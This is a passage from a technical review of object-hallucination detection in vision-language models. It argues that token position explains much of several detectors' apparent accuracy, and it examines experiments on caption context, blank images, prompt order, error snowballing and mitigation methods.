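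- Contextual Lens (CL) takes the highest cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors align) between the object word and any image token.
- Global-Local Similarity (GLSim), from Park and Li (2025), in *GLSim*, averages the word's similarity to the most relevant image patches and its similarity to the last token of the prompt.
- SVAR sums attention to the image over chosen layers. Jiang and colleagues justified it with averages that they hadn't adjusted for position.
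- The Prelim Attention Score (PAS), from Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, sums attention to the caption written so far, by default in the first layer.

Chen and colleagues reversed the sign of some scores so that a high score always means a likely hallucination.

### Position as a detector

The baseline scores each object by the token position of its first mention, without using the image or the caption's wording.

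Chen and colleagues used two metrics, the AUROC and the AUPRC. The AUROC is again the share of pairs in which the hallucinated object gets the higher score. The AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which we draw by flagging objects one at a time from the highest score to the lowest. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated objects flagged so far. The AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and a random detector's AUPRC equals the hallucination rate.

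The AUROC and AUPRC can differ a great deal when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hallucinated objects and 20% of real ones. Among 200 hallucinated and 800 real objects, it flags 160 of each, for a precision of 50%. Among 50 hallucinated and 950 real objects, it flags 40 and 190, and precision drops to 17%. This drop lowers the AUPRC but doesn't affect the AUROC.

The precision-recall score also depends on which class counts as the target. For GLSim on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Park and Li treat real objects as the target and report 94.2%, while Chen and colleagues treat hallucinations as the target and report 60.7%. The AUROC doesn't depend on this choice, and the two papers report nearly the same value (83.7% and 83.5%).

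These are the averages over the six models:

| Detector | AUROC (%) | AUPRC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 21.4 |
| NLL | 70.3 | 41.0 |
| Entropy | 71.9 | 42.2 |
| CL | 73.2 | 43.4 |
| IC | 76.2 | 48.1 |
| GLSim | 79.5 | 49.3 |
| PAS | 81.2 | 48.7 |
| SVAR | 81.3 | 50.4 |
| Token position | 79.7 | 45.5 |
| Relative position | 80.5 | 49.0 |

Token position beats five of the seven detectors on AUROC and comes within 1.6 points of the best, but it beats only three on AUPRC. Relative position scores higher on both metrics, but it can't be computed until the caption is finished.

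The averages hide a large difference between models. In the next table, each position cell gives token position first and relative position second.

| Model | Position, AUROC (%) | Best detector, AUROC (%) | Position, AUPRC (%) | Best detector, AUPRC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.4 / 84.7 | PAS, 84.0 | 54.7 / 59.8 | GLSim, 60.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.2 / 84.6 | PAS, 83.4 | 50.9 / 56.3 | GLSim, 54.4 |
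| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.5 / 88.7 | PAS, 89.1 | 66.3 / 67.9 | IC, 73.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9 / 74.2 | SVAR, 79.3 | 37.2 / 39.1 | SVAR, 50.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.0 / 77.8 | SVAR, 81.0 | 37.0 / 41.2 | SVAR, 48.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 72.2 / 72.7 | GLSim, 80.2 | 27.2 / 29.7 | GLSim, 40.5 |

Relative token position has a higher AUROC than any of the seven detectors for both LLaVA models. For the three newer models, the best detector for each scores 4 to 8 points higher than token position in AUROC and 11 to 13 points higher in AUPRC. Choosing the best detector after seeing the results slightly favors the detectors, but not enough to explain these gaps.

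The models' age may not explain the difference. The three older models all use Vicuna as their language model and the newer ones don't, so Vicuna could be the cause. Qwen3.5-9B, a successor to Qwen3-VL, also goes against the trend, with position reaching an AUROC of 78.3% and the best detector (GLSim) only 79.7%.

### Why nobody noticed earlier

The papers that introduced GLSim and PAS compare their detectors with several others but not with token position. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, position would have ranked near the top of both tables.

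The rival detectors' published scores also vary a lot from paper to paper. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues report an AUROC of 64.1% for GLSim on this model, almost 20 points below the figure in GLSim's own paper. Park and Li report 74.7% for SVAR, while Hoang-Xuan and colleagues report 81.5%. When scores are this unstable, a new detector can look like a large advance over its rivals. The position baseline has no layers or weights to choose, so it is harder to get wrong.

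Hoang-Xuan and colleagues did publish a result that pointed to position. They argue that a model hallucinates when it relies on its own text instead of the image, and that PAS measures this reliance. But they also tested attention to other kinds of token:

| Attention to | First layer, AUROC (%) | All layers, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Caption so far | 84.2 | 83.7 |
| Image | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Instruction | 83.9 | 79.7 |
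| Marker at the start of the input | 83.1 | 74.0 |

These figures are for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The instruction was the same for every photograph and the start marker has no content, yet in the first layer the share of attention on either one works almost as well as PAS. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to correlations between the attention shares. The simplest explanation is that the growing caption dilutes attention to the other tokens. All four scores are also close to the 83.4% that Chen and colleagues got from position alone.

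Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also tested their hypothesis more directly, with weaker results. They compared the model's prediction for each word given the actual image with its average prediction over 80 other images, one for each object category. If the image made little difference, they treated the word as a likely hallucination. The three versions of this score reached only 71.7% to 76.6% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They blame noise in the estimate, which is possible, but PAS would also do better if much of its success came from position. On MiniGPT-4, the best of the direct scores beat PAS, with 88.1% against 85.6%.

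### Deleting or replacing the earlier sentences

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the scores from CL, GLSim, SVAR and PAS all have a rank correlation of at least 0.70 with token position, compared with at most 0.43 for IC and the black-box methods. Some correlation is unavoidable because hallucinated objects come later. But given how late they come in this model, a detector that sorted objects into real and hallucinated without mistakes would have a correlation of only about 0.48.

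A correlation doesn't show what a score depends on, so Chen and colleagues edited the text before an object in two ways and recomputed the object's score. An example is the three-sentence caption about the woman and her laptop, which ends, "There is also a cup near her hand."

The deletion test removes every complete sentence before the object. This leaves only the last sentence and moves "cup" from word 23 to word 5. The score can then change because the cup comes earlier, because the woman, the laptop and the cat are no longer mentioned, or both.

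The replacement test swaps each earlier sentence for a neutral one of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." In this example, that sentence would appear twice, removing the earlier content but keeping "cup" as word 23.

The difference between the two results estimates the effect of position. If $\Delta_{\text{del}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rep}}$ are the changes in score after deletion and replacement, then

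$$\text{share due to position} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{del}} - \Delta_{\text{rep}}}{\Delta_{\text{del}}}$$

If a score falls by 1.5 after deletion and by 0.5 after replacement, position accounts for 1.0 of the 1.5, or 67%.

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, Chen and colleagues used objects from the fifth sentence onwards so that there was enough text to remove. Position accounted for about 20% of the fall in CL's score, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. Chen and colleagues score only first mentions, so their edits can't turn a repeated mention into a first one. That would have been a problem because repetition strongly affects image attention.

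Deleting most of the earlier caption tokens was bound to change both attention scores. PAS sums attention over those tokens, while SVAR measures the image's share of attention, which is diluted less when there is less text. "Position" in this test therefore includes the amount of earlier text.

Position accounts for 93% of the fall in SVAR's accuracy when sentences are deleted, which doesn't mean it accounts for 93% of the accuracy itself. If a detector added a position term to a signal taken only from the image, deleting sentences would change only the position term. Position would then account for 100% of the fall, however much the image signal helped the detector. We need the tests with blank images and combined detectors to find out whether SVAR contains any other useful signal.

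The replacement text isn't perfect either. Chen and colleagues had a language model write only eight neutral sentences, so long captions often repeated them. The researchers concede that these sentences still carry some information, and a string of bland remarks about lighting and perspective might itself affect the model.

Of the other three detectors, IC didn't change, because it uses only the image tokens, which come before the caption and so don't depend on it. NLL and entropy tended to rise or stay the same. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model gives a word a lower probability without the sentences that led up to it, which would make black-box methods more likely to flag that word.

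In the newer models, position had a smaller direct effect on the white-box scores, but SVAR and PAS still depended on it more consistently than CL and GLSim did. For CL and GLSim, either the replacement test accounted for most of the fall or, with CL, the score hardly changed.

All of these edits leave the object word in place and test how a detector's score changes. They don't test whether the model would still have written "cup" after different sentences, so the results are not evidence about what causes hallucinations.

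### Replacing the photograph with a blank image

Chen and colleagues next kept the captions and labels but replaced each photograph with a plain grey image. A detector that depends on what the photograph shows should now do no better than chance.

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, NLL, entropy and IC fell to chance or below, and CL and GLSim ended up just above chance. SVAR and PAS hardly got worse, so the content of the photograph apparently adds very little to their detection. A detector could in principle still use information about the photograph from the caption, because the model had the photograph as input when it wrote the caption. But the performance of SVAR and PAS barely changed when neutral sentences replaced the earlier content, so it most likely comes from position.

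The result was similar for LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP. The exceptions were SVAR on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, and PAS on InternVL2, all of which got worse without the photograph. Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 are also two of the three models in which SVAR clearly beats position, so image attention probably carries some information about accuracy in those two models. This doesn't seem to be a steady trend, since SVAR was less sensitive to the image in Qwen3.5 than in Qwen3-VL.

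If the fall in NLL takes its score below chance, hallucinated objects are easier to predict from the text alone than real ones, as the context hypothesis predicts. Liu and colleagues' work on text inertia did not include this comparison. But hallucinated objects also come later, with more text to predict them from, so the comparison would have to match positions to provide much evidence for the hypothesis.

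Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to sort hallucinations into two groups. They called a hallucination language-based if the model still predicted the same object at that point in the caption without the photograph, and image-sensitive if it didn't. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, every white-box detector beat the black-box ones on language-based hallucinations, by 12 to 24 points of AUPRC. On image-sensitive hallucinations, the black-box detectors did about as well as the white-box ones and beat some of them by up to 11 points.

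They conclude that white-box detectors owe their advantage to language-based hallucinations. The sorting rule may exaggerate that advantage. It counts a hallucination as language-based only if the text alone makes it the model's top prediction. The model will often be confident about such a word when given the photograph too, and NLL and entropy rate confident predictions as unlikely to be hallucinations. The rule therefore selects the cases that black-box methods are most likely to miss. Language-based hallucinations may also come later on average, because more text makes the next object easier to guess, and that would favour any detector that depends on position.

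### Asking for small objects first

If token position predicts hallucination only because models usually describe large objects before small ones, it should stop doing so when that order changes. Chen and colleagues tested this by telling the models to begin with the "least obvious, smallest, or hardest-to-see elements" of the image and then describe the most prominent objects. To make the results comparable, they evaluated the detectors mainly on objects that a model mentioned under both this prompt and the original one.

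LLaVA-1.5-13B now hallucinated much earlier in the caption, and token position detected hallucinations no better than the black-box methods did. SVAR and PAS fell to near chance, behind IC, CL and GLSim. They also dropped sharply on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, but less on the three newer models. This is probably the paper's most serious result for anyone who wants to use a detector, because an ordinary change of instructions made two of the leading methods nearly useless on some models.

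By contrast, a prompt that asked for the most obvious objects first raised the AUROC of token position in most models. It rose from 73.9% to 77.1% for Qwen3-VL, from 72.2% to 75.1% for Gemma 4 and from 77.0% to 78.7% for InternVL2, but fell slightly for InstructBLIP. The published figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B are identical under both prompts. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the model is insensitive to the wording, but a copying error seems at least as likely. Position appears to predict hallucination better the more strictly a model mentions objects in order of prominence.

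The small-objects prompt shows that hallucination doesn't require a late position. This fits the idea that some objects are prone to hallucination wherever the model names them, but a late position could still add risk of its own.

Comparing only objects that appear in both captions leaves out the most informative cases. Suppose the model invented a cup late in the original caption because of all the text before it, but didn't invent one when it described small things first. The cup appears in only one caption, so the comparison excludes it and keeps only the hallucinations that occur in both orders.

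The prompt itself may also cause hallucinations. A model told to start with things that are hard to see may invent some, particularly if the photograph contains few. A fairer test would keep the named object the same and vary only its position in the caption.

### Other images and labels

Chen and colleagues repeated the main experiments with random sampling instead of greedy decoding and found the same patterns in three trials. They also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to remove words that didn't refer to objects in the scene, such as "phone" in "phone number". This removed 10% to 15% of the objects in the three newer models' captions and didn't change the pattern of results. But Claude was given only the caption, so it couldn't correct labels where a real object was missing from the annotations.

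Changing the dataset made more difference. Objects365 has 365 object categories instead of 80, and more annotated objects per image. Token position had an average AUROC of 66.0% there, compared with 71.4% for GLSim, the best detector.

| Model, on Objects365 | Token position, AUROC (%) | Best detector, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.9 | GLSim, 75.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72.1 | GLSim, 74.6 |
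| InstructBLIP-7B | 75.8 | PAS, 76.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.8 | SVAR, 71.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 62.3 | IC, 69.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 56.2 | GLSim, 71.6 |

Position remains a strong baseline on this dataset for the three older models, but for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 it is only a little better than guessing, and the best detectors are about 15 points ahead. Chen and colleagues describe position as still competitive because on AUPRC it beats at least one white-box detector for every model except Qwen3-VL. That is a low bar, since the only one it beats for Gemma 4 is CL, which scores below chance.

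One possible reason is that Objects365 lists more of the small objects that MSCOCO's annotators left out, so fewer real objects late in captions should be mislabeled as hallucinations. But a fuller list should also lower the hallucination rate, and the average rate was higher on Objects365 (38.8%) than on MSCOCO (21.4%). Matching words to 365 categories may instead create more false labels throughout the caption, which would make every detector look worse.

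The study uses only open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues caution that frontier models may hallucinate at different rates. Their results also cover only objects in image descriptions. Position could hardly predict anything in a one-word answer to a question about an image.

### Combining the detectors

If detectors contain information beyond position, adding them to position should improve detection. Chen and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, which gives each score a weight and adds them up. They trained on 5,000 images and evaluated on 5,000 others. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the AUPRC rose as follows:

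| Scores in the combined detector | AUPRC (%) |
|---|---|
| Token position | 51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 53 |
| + CL and GLSim | 61 |
| + IC | 66 |
| + NLL and entropy | 71 |

SVAR and PAS add almost nothing, which agrees with the blank-image test. Relative position alone reaches 56%, more than token position, SVAR and PAS together. NLL and entropy are among the weakest individual detectors but, surprisingly, they add five points to the combination of all the others (last row), presumably because they catch hallucinations that the others miss. The full combination has an AUROC of 89%, compared with 83% for position.

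The gain credited to each pair depends on the order in which Chen and colleagues added the pairs. For example, CL might have contributed less if IC had come first. The total gain of 20 points doesn't depend on the order, and it is good evidence that the model's internal states and output probabilities contain information about hallucination that position lacks.

In Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, SVAR and PAS did improve substantially on position, while NLL and entropy helped less than they had with LLaVA. Which detectors are worth combining therefore depends on the model. In *EnsemHalDet*, Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026) tested detectors on questions about images and also found that combined detectors beat single ones. Zohrabi and colleagues also combine signals, but they estimate the effect of position separately, which makes it easier to see what the internal signals contribute.

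Some of the differences between models seem to come from their internal representations rather than from the captions they write. Chen and colleagues had one model write a caption and another process it, then computed CL and GLSim from the second model's internal states. CL did worst when Gemma 4 was the second model, and GLSim did worst when Qwen3-VL was, whichever model wrote the caption. They draw no firm conclusion, but a detector based only on position would have given nearly the same result with any second model.

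## Experiments that change the context of a caption

To find out whether context causes hallucinations, researchers have to go a step beyond Chen and colleagues' edits and have the model generate its words again after the context changes. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* to test whether late hallucinations come from length itself or from a growing reliance on context.

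They use "context" to mean the image, the user's instructions, and the text the model has already written. The context hypothesis is only about the model's own text, so evidence for their account isn't always evidence for that hypothesis.

### Cropped images and enriched prompts

Zheng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4, all from 2023. Most of their analyses use 500 MSCOCO images. The cropping and prompt experiments use only 50, because someone had to annotate the cropped images by hand.

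In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues cropped each image to a central square with about a third of the original area. In the other, they kept the whole image, added two sentences describing it to the prompt, and asked the model for other details. Hallucinated objects had an earlier relative position in both experiments, and the researchers conclude that length alone doesn't explain where these objects appear.

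Fifty images is a small sample. Lee's captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B had about one hallucinated mention each, so each condition would have about 50. If the relative positions of these mentions had a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference in mean position between two conditions would have a standard error of 0.05, so a shift of less than about 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

A more basic problem with the prompt experiment is that counting from the start of the caption leaves out the text that is now in the prompt. Suppose we move the first two sentences of the caption about the woman and her laptop into the prompt, and the model writes only the third. "Cup" goes from word 23 of 26 to word 5 of 8, and its relative position drops from 0.88 to 0.63, even though the model has read the same sentences before writing it.

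Relative position can also change because the caption's length changes. In this invented example, a hallucination originally stands at token 60 of 100:

| What the new prompt does | Token position | Caption length | Relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original caption) | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Makes the model hallucinate sooner | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Supplies the first 20 tokens itself | 40 | 80 | 0.50 |
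| Adds 20 tokens of closing remarks | 60 | 120 | 0.50 |

Only the second row shows a model that hallucinates after less text, but a plot of relative position can't distinguish it from the last two rows. Reporting token positions and caption lengths, and counting the sentences in the prompt as earlier text, would help separate these cases.

### What cropping changes

Cropping avoids that problem because it doesn't move text into the prompt. Zheng and colleagues think a cropped image leads to earlier hallucinations because it contains fewer recognisable objects. They call the pressure to keep adding objects "completeness", and the idea is essentially the exhaustion explanation. Cropping tests this explanation better than comparing sparse and cluttered photographs, which may differ in many other ways.

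But cropping also changes how hard the objects are to recognise. It cuts through some of them and removes the surroundings that help to identify others. It makes the rest easier to see, because models such as LLaVA-1.5 resize every image to a fixed size and so magnify whatever is left. A model might hallucinate earlier because it misreads an object cut off at the edge, even though it still has plenty to describe.

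The crop also changes which objects count as absent. Suppose a photograph shows a dining table with chairs around it, and the crop keeps only the middle of the table. If the model mentions a chair, that would count as a hallucination even though the full photograph contains chairs. Chairs are likely to be near a dining table, and people would make the same inference. Counting the new hallucinations that name objects from the discarded part of the photograph would show how often this happens.

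### More information in a prompt of the same length

Zheng and colleagues also ran a version of the prompt experiment that controlled for prompt length. Every prompt had four sentences. Zero, one or two of them described the image, and the rest were instructions and filler. The average relative position of hallucinations was earlier when the prompt described more of the image.

This is the paper's best evidence against an effect of text length alone. Suppose the prompt always has 60 words, and when it describes the image, the hallucinated word "cup" moves from word 23 of the caption to word 5. The model has then processed 64 words before "cup" instead of 82. If hallucinations occurred simply because there was more earlier text, or because that text diluted attention to the image, they shouldn't appear after less text. This argument holds only if the hallucinations moved to earlier token positions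 as well as earlier relative positions, which is likely if the model skips what the prompt has already described.

The wording of the prompts is a weakness, however. The prompts with a description introduce it with "I already know that" and then ask for "any other details of the image", while the prompt without one asks the model to describe the image in detail. The model may therefore skip the most prominent objects because it has been told to, and start with ones that are harder to recognise. Chen and colleagues' small-objects prompt also moved hallucinations earlier in the caption, although it contained no description of the image.

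A better comparison would keep the request for other details and change which objects the prompt describes. If the prompt described two small objects instead of two prominent ones, the model could still start its caption with the prominent objects. Hallucinations should then stay late if they depend on object difficulty. If they depend on the amount of information in the prompt, they should appear earlier with either prompt.

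The average position of hallucinations also doesn't measure how many there are. A model given an accurate description could make fewer mistakes but make them earlier in the caption. The error rate at each token position would be a more useful measure of whether context makes captions less reliable.

### The same hallucinations under different prompts

Zheng and colleagues then gave each model five different prompts for the same image and counted how many of the five captions contained each hallucinated object. On average, about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in only one caption.

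That figure makes hallucinations look more repetitive than they are, because it counts an object once for every caption in which it appears. Of 100 appearances, 30 would belong to 30 objects that appeared once each. The other 70 would belong to between 14 objects (if each appeared in all five captions) and 35 (if each appeared in two). Between 46% and 68% of the distinct hallucinated objects therefore appeared under only one prompt.

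Even so, many hallucinations recur after different earlier text. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that models extrapolate from the image in fixed ways. The recurrence also suggests that the exact wording of the earlier sentences often doesn't matter much, which is some evidence against the narrow context hypothesis. But the five captions probably mention many of the same real objects, and these could lead to the same hallucination each time.

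Labelling errors would also recur, because if annotators missed a real traffic light, CHAIR would count every mention of it as a hallucination. Feng and colleagues judged many of CHAIR's flags unjustified, so such errors could account for much of the repetition. Objects that a model invents in many images, such as people or chairs, would recur by chance as well. Comparing the repetition rate for captions of the same image with the rate for randomly paired images would show how much of the repetition is specific to the image.

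### Hallucinated objects with similar attention

Zheng and colleagues' explanation has two parts, completeness and coherence. To be coherent, a model has to stay consistent with what it has written, which keeps its attention on regions it has already described, but it also has to avoid repeating itself, which shifts its attention to other regions. They suggest that this conflict spreads attention thinly over the image and leads to hallucinations.

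To test this, they recorded each object word's attention map over the image, then calculated the cosine similarity between the maps for pairs of objects in the same caption. Pairs of hallucinated objects had more similar maps than pairs of real ones.

They don't report matching the pairs by position, and hallucinated pairs probably occur at different positions in the caption from real pairs. Suppose a caption mentions eight objects spaced 10 tokens apart, and only the last two are hallucinated. The hallucinated pair is 10 tokens apart at the end of the caption. The six real objects form 15 pairs, which occur earlier and are 23 tokens apart on average. Nearby words share most of their preceding text, so their attention maps might be similar whether or not the objects are real.

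Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the overall level of attention, so dilution by the caption can't produce the difference unless it also changes how attention is spread over the image. But two objects mentioned late in a caption could have similar attention maps because of the drift towards irrelevant patches that Jung and colleagues saw there. A fair test would compare hallucinated pairs with real pairs at similar positions in the caption and with similar distances between the two mentions.

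Zheng and colleagues compare a detector based on the similarity between objects' attention maps with relative position. When the model is about to end its caption, they replace the end token with "There is also", which forces it to name one more object. The detector scores each earlier object by how closely its attention map matches that of the forced object.

| Model | Relative position, AUROC (%) | Similarity to forced object, AUROC (%) |
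|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.7 | 82.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 70.5 | 76.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 71.1 | 76.2 |

Similarity does 5 to 12 points better, so it probably isn't just another measure of relative position. But the forced object is at the very end of the text, so part of the score may still reflect how close an object is to the end.

The position baseline is also surprisingly weak. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 84.7% for relative position, which would beat the similarity score. They counted only the first mention of each object, and repeated mentions may explain the difference. One LLaVA caption in Zheng and colleagues' paper mentions the horses and lighthouse again at the end. Such endings put real objects very late in the caption, which makes position a worse detector if every mention counts. Consistent with this, a threshold on relative position that wrongly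 flagged 5% of LLaVA's real objects caught only 4.3% of its hallucinated ones.

Forcing the model to continue could also test exhaustion directly. If the model stops when it has run out of objects, the object it names after "There is also" should be hallucinated much more often than the last object in its original caption. The later position and the awkward continuation might also raise the rate, so the best comparison would be with the same words inserted at a similar position in a caption that the model wasn't about to end.

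### Using the hypothesis to reduce hallucinations

Zheng and colleagues treat the success of HalTrapper, their method for reducing hallucinations, as further support for their explanation. HalTrapper collects suspected hallucinations from the similarity score and from a prompt that asks the model to imagine objects outside the frame. It then runs the model twice at each step, once normally and once with the names of the suspected objects inserted after the image. If $\ell$ is a word's normal score and $\ell'$ its score with the names inserted, the new score is

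$$(1+\alpha)\,\ell - \alpha\,\ell'$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a word that scores 4 normally and 6 with the names inserted ends up at 2, while a word that scores 4 both times stays at 4. The method penalises words that become more likely when the names are in the context.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, CHAIR_S fell from 52.2% to 41.6%. Average caption length (100.8 to 100.0) and recall (80.3% to 80.1%) hardly changed, so shorter captions can't explain the improvement. On the AMBER benchmark, the share of responses with a hallucination also fell for two newer models, from 50.3% to 46.1% for Qwen2-VL and from 37.5% to 32.7% for Janus-Pro-7B.

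This is good evidence that the list contains many of the objects the model was about to hallucinate. But suppressing those objects would reduce hallucinations regardless of why the model was likely to name them, even if the cause was poor visual perception. Zheng and colleagues also cite the result that the hallucinations they detect have nearly the same distribution of positions as hallucinations in general. This doesn't identify the cause either, because any detector that caught the same share of hallucinations at every position would produce that match.

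### Asking about each object separately

Another way to test the role of context is to remove the caption while keeping the image and object the same. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* does this with 500 captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B. A language model extracted the objects in each caption, and LLaVA then answered a yes-or-no question about whether each one was in the image. It answered "no" in about 10% of cases, contradicting its own caption.

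As an independent check, three object detectors together assigned lower probabilities to the objects that LLaVA denied were present, so its "no" answers were usually more accurate than its captions. The paper concludes that some hallucinations come from language patterns during caption writing and not from a misunderstanding of the image.

The same result also suggests an upper limit on the share of hallucinated objects that LLaVA rejects. Chen and colleagues found that about 25% of the objects in this model's captions were hallucinated. If that rate applies here, and every "no" was about a hallucinated object, LLaVA answered "no" for 40% of its hallucinated objects and "yes" for the other 60%. The 40% is probably too high, because LLaVA also answers "no" for some real objects. The estimate is rough, since Chen and colleagues counted only objects in MSCOCO's 80 categories and this experiment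 has no such restriction.

The question names the object, which may encourage a "yes", so the confirmed hallucinations aren't necessarily failures of vision. The withdrawn ones weren't necessarily caused by the caption's text either, because answering yes or no is a different task from choosing a word from a large vocabulary, and LLaVA-1.5's training included short-answer questions.

Splitting the answers by position would make this experiment much more informative. If accumulated text causes late hallucinations, LLaVA should contradict a larger share of the hallucinations from the end of a caption than of those from the beginning. If it contradicted both groups at the same rate, the difference between writing a caption and answering a question would better explain the contradictions.

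### Removing the image from a finished caption

The same paper also measures the effect of removing the image. LLaVA first captioned a picture of young men playing a video game. The researchers then fed the caption back to the model without the picture and compared the next-word probabilities at each step with the original ones. At many steps, the two were nearly the same. The picture made the most difference at the start of the caption and at the start of some later sentences.

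This comparison covers only one caption, and the model didn't write a new one without the image. As in Ren and colleagues' measurements, the caption itself carries information from the image.

A larger test in the paper is more useful for the question of position. The researchers trained classifiers to find inaccurate text in captions of 2,000 images, using the model's internal state at each token. They compared the states with and without the image, using the $F_1$ score for inaccurate tokens:

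| Input to the classifier | $F_1$ for inaccurate tokens |
|---|---|
| State without the image | 0.64 |
| State with the image | 0.66 |
| Difference between the two states | 0.72 |

The classifier did almost as well without the image as with it. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned where in a caption errors tend to occur, since the internal state carries information about position. It could also have learned which objects tend to be invented. Position is especially helpful for predicting these labels, because a hallucinated object usually causes most of its sentence to be labeled inaccurate. A classifier given only the token position would show how much of the 0.64 comes from position and how much the image adds.

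### Correcting an early sentence

If earlier mistakes cause later ones, correcting a mistake should improve the rest of the caption. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing a single sentence. They had the model write five candidates for the second sentence, used an object detector to choose one without hallucinated objects, and let the model continue from there. The later sentences contained fewer hallucinated objects and more real ones than those in the original captions. Correcting only the third sentence had a similar effect.

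Both versions use the same image, so image difficulty can't explain the difference. The third sentence still follows two others, so its position changes very little. Of the caption experiments covered here, this one comes closest to changing only the content of the earlier text.

The replacement may differ from the original in more than accuracy. The original captions used greedy decoding, while the new sentence was randomly sampled. A sentence that passes the detector may also name fewer objects, which would leave more real objects for later sentences and delay exhaustion. This would explain the increase in real objects just as well as an end to snowballing would. A better control would be a randomly sampled sentence that named as many objects as the corrected one but hadn't gone through the detector.

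Repeated mentions could also exaggerate the effect. If the second sentence invents a cup and the fourth mentions it again, correcting the second sentence may remove both mentions. This helps the caption's reader, but it is less interesting than an invented cup leading the model to invent a spoon. Counting only objects that the caption hadn't mentioned before would separate these two cases.

Peng and colleagues also applied the correction to every sentence, which reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with a hallucination from 52.7% to 33.5% on the Object HalBench benchmark. This drop doesn't measure how far errors spread, because the detector removes hallucinations directly from each sentence.

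### Inserting a false description

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, built 4,973 conversations in which the model seems to have already described an image and then has to answer a question about it. ChatGPT wrote each description to contradict the right answer. For comparison, the models also answered the same questions with no earlier conversation, after a true description, and after an irrelevant question and answer.

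The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, all from 2023.

| Model | Question alone | After irrelevant exchange | After true description | After false description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2 | 65.4 | 89.3 | 15.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9 | 74.6 | 87.8 | 20.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 59.9 | 54.9 | 86.1 | 4.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 67.7 | 5.8 |

The true and false descriptions are similar in length, and the answers are only a word or a phrase, so neither the amount of text nor token position can explain the difference between the last two columns. That difference is 74 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B. These models followed the text over the image. On questions that LLaVA had answered correctly without a description, it switched to the false answer 78% of the time when given the false description.

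GPT-4V, the strongest model tested, was much less easily misled. Its accuracy fell from 60.5% to 52.0%, and it sometimes corrected the false description. This suggests that dependence on earlier text varies a lot between models, and that results for LLaVA-1.5 may not generalize well to stronger ones.

The experiment also differs considerably from ordinary captioning. Each question is about the detail that is wrong in the description, so a model can give the false answer by repeating what it has read. In a caption, the snowball hypothesis requires one error, such as an invented cup, to lead to a new mistake about something else. Zhong and colleagues found that models almost always accepted invented objects in the description. This could explain why a model keeps mentioning an invented cup in its caption, but not why it then adds a spoon.

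Zhong and colleagues also ran a smaller preliminary study with hallucinations that GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 had produced themselves. They selected questions that a model could answer correctly without its faulty description, then asked them again after the description. More than 59% of the answers repeated the hallucination, so the effect isn't limited to text written by ChatGPT.

### Long answers without an image

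Models also make more mistakes in longer answers when they write about facts instead of images. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three explanations separately. They asked GPT-4o for biographies and found that 94.5% of its claims were correct at about 100 words, but only 90.5% at about 500. To test whether errors spread, they put a mistake into the first sentence. The rest of the biography was 91.2% correct, compared with 90.8% without the mistake. To test the effect of earlier text, they asked for a 200-word section on the person's career after a section on early life. Lengthening the first section from about 100 to 400 words left the accuracy of the career section almost unchanged (92.5% and 92.3%). But accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points when they asked for 400 words on one topic instead of 200 on each of two. They conclude that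 the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. A captioning model may similarly run out of objects it recognises. The test of spreading errors was rather weak, since a wrong birth date, as in their example, is unlikely to cause mistakes about a career. The experiments also covered only one model, and biographies have no image for the text to compete with.

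## Trials of hallucination fixes with caption length held constant

Zheng and colleagues cited the success of HalTrapper as support for their explanation of hallucination, and many other papers argue similarly. Researchers suspect that a model attends too little to the image, build a method that makes it attend more, and find that its CHAIR scores fall. This looks like better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the supposed cause and the outcome changed with it.

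The argument holds only if the method changed nothing else that affects hallucination. This was already a problem in 2018, when captioning systems with an attention mechanism hallucinated less than those without. Rohrbach and colleagues concluded that much of the gain came from the image features these systems could access rather than from the attention mechanism.

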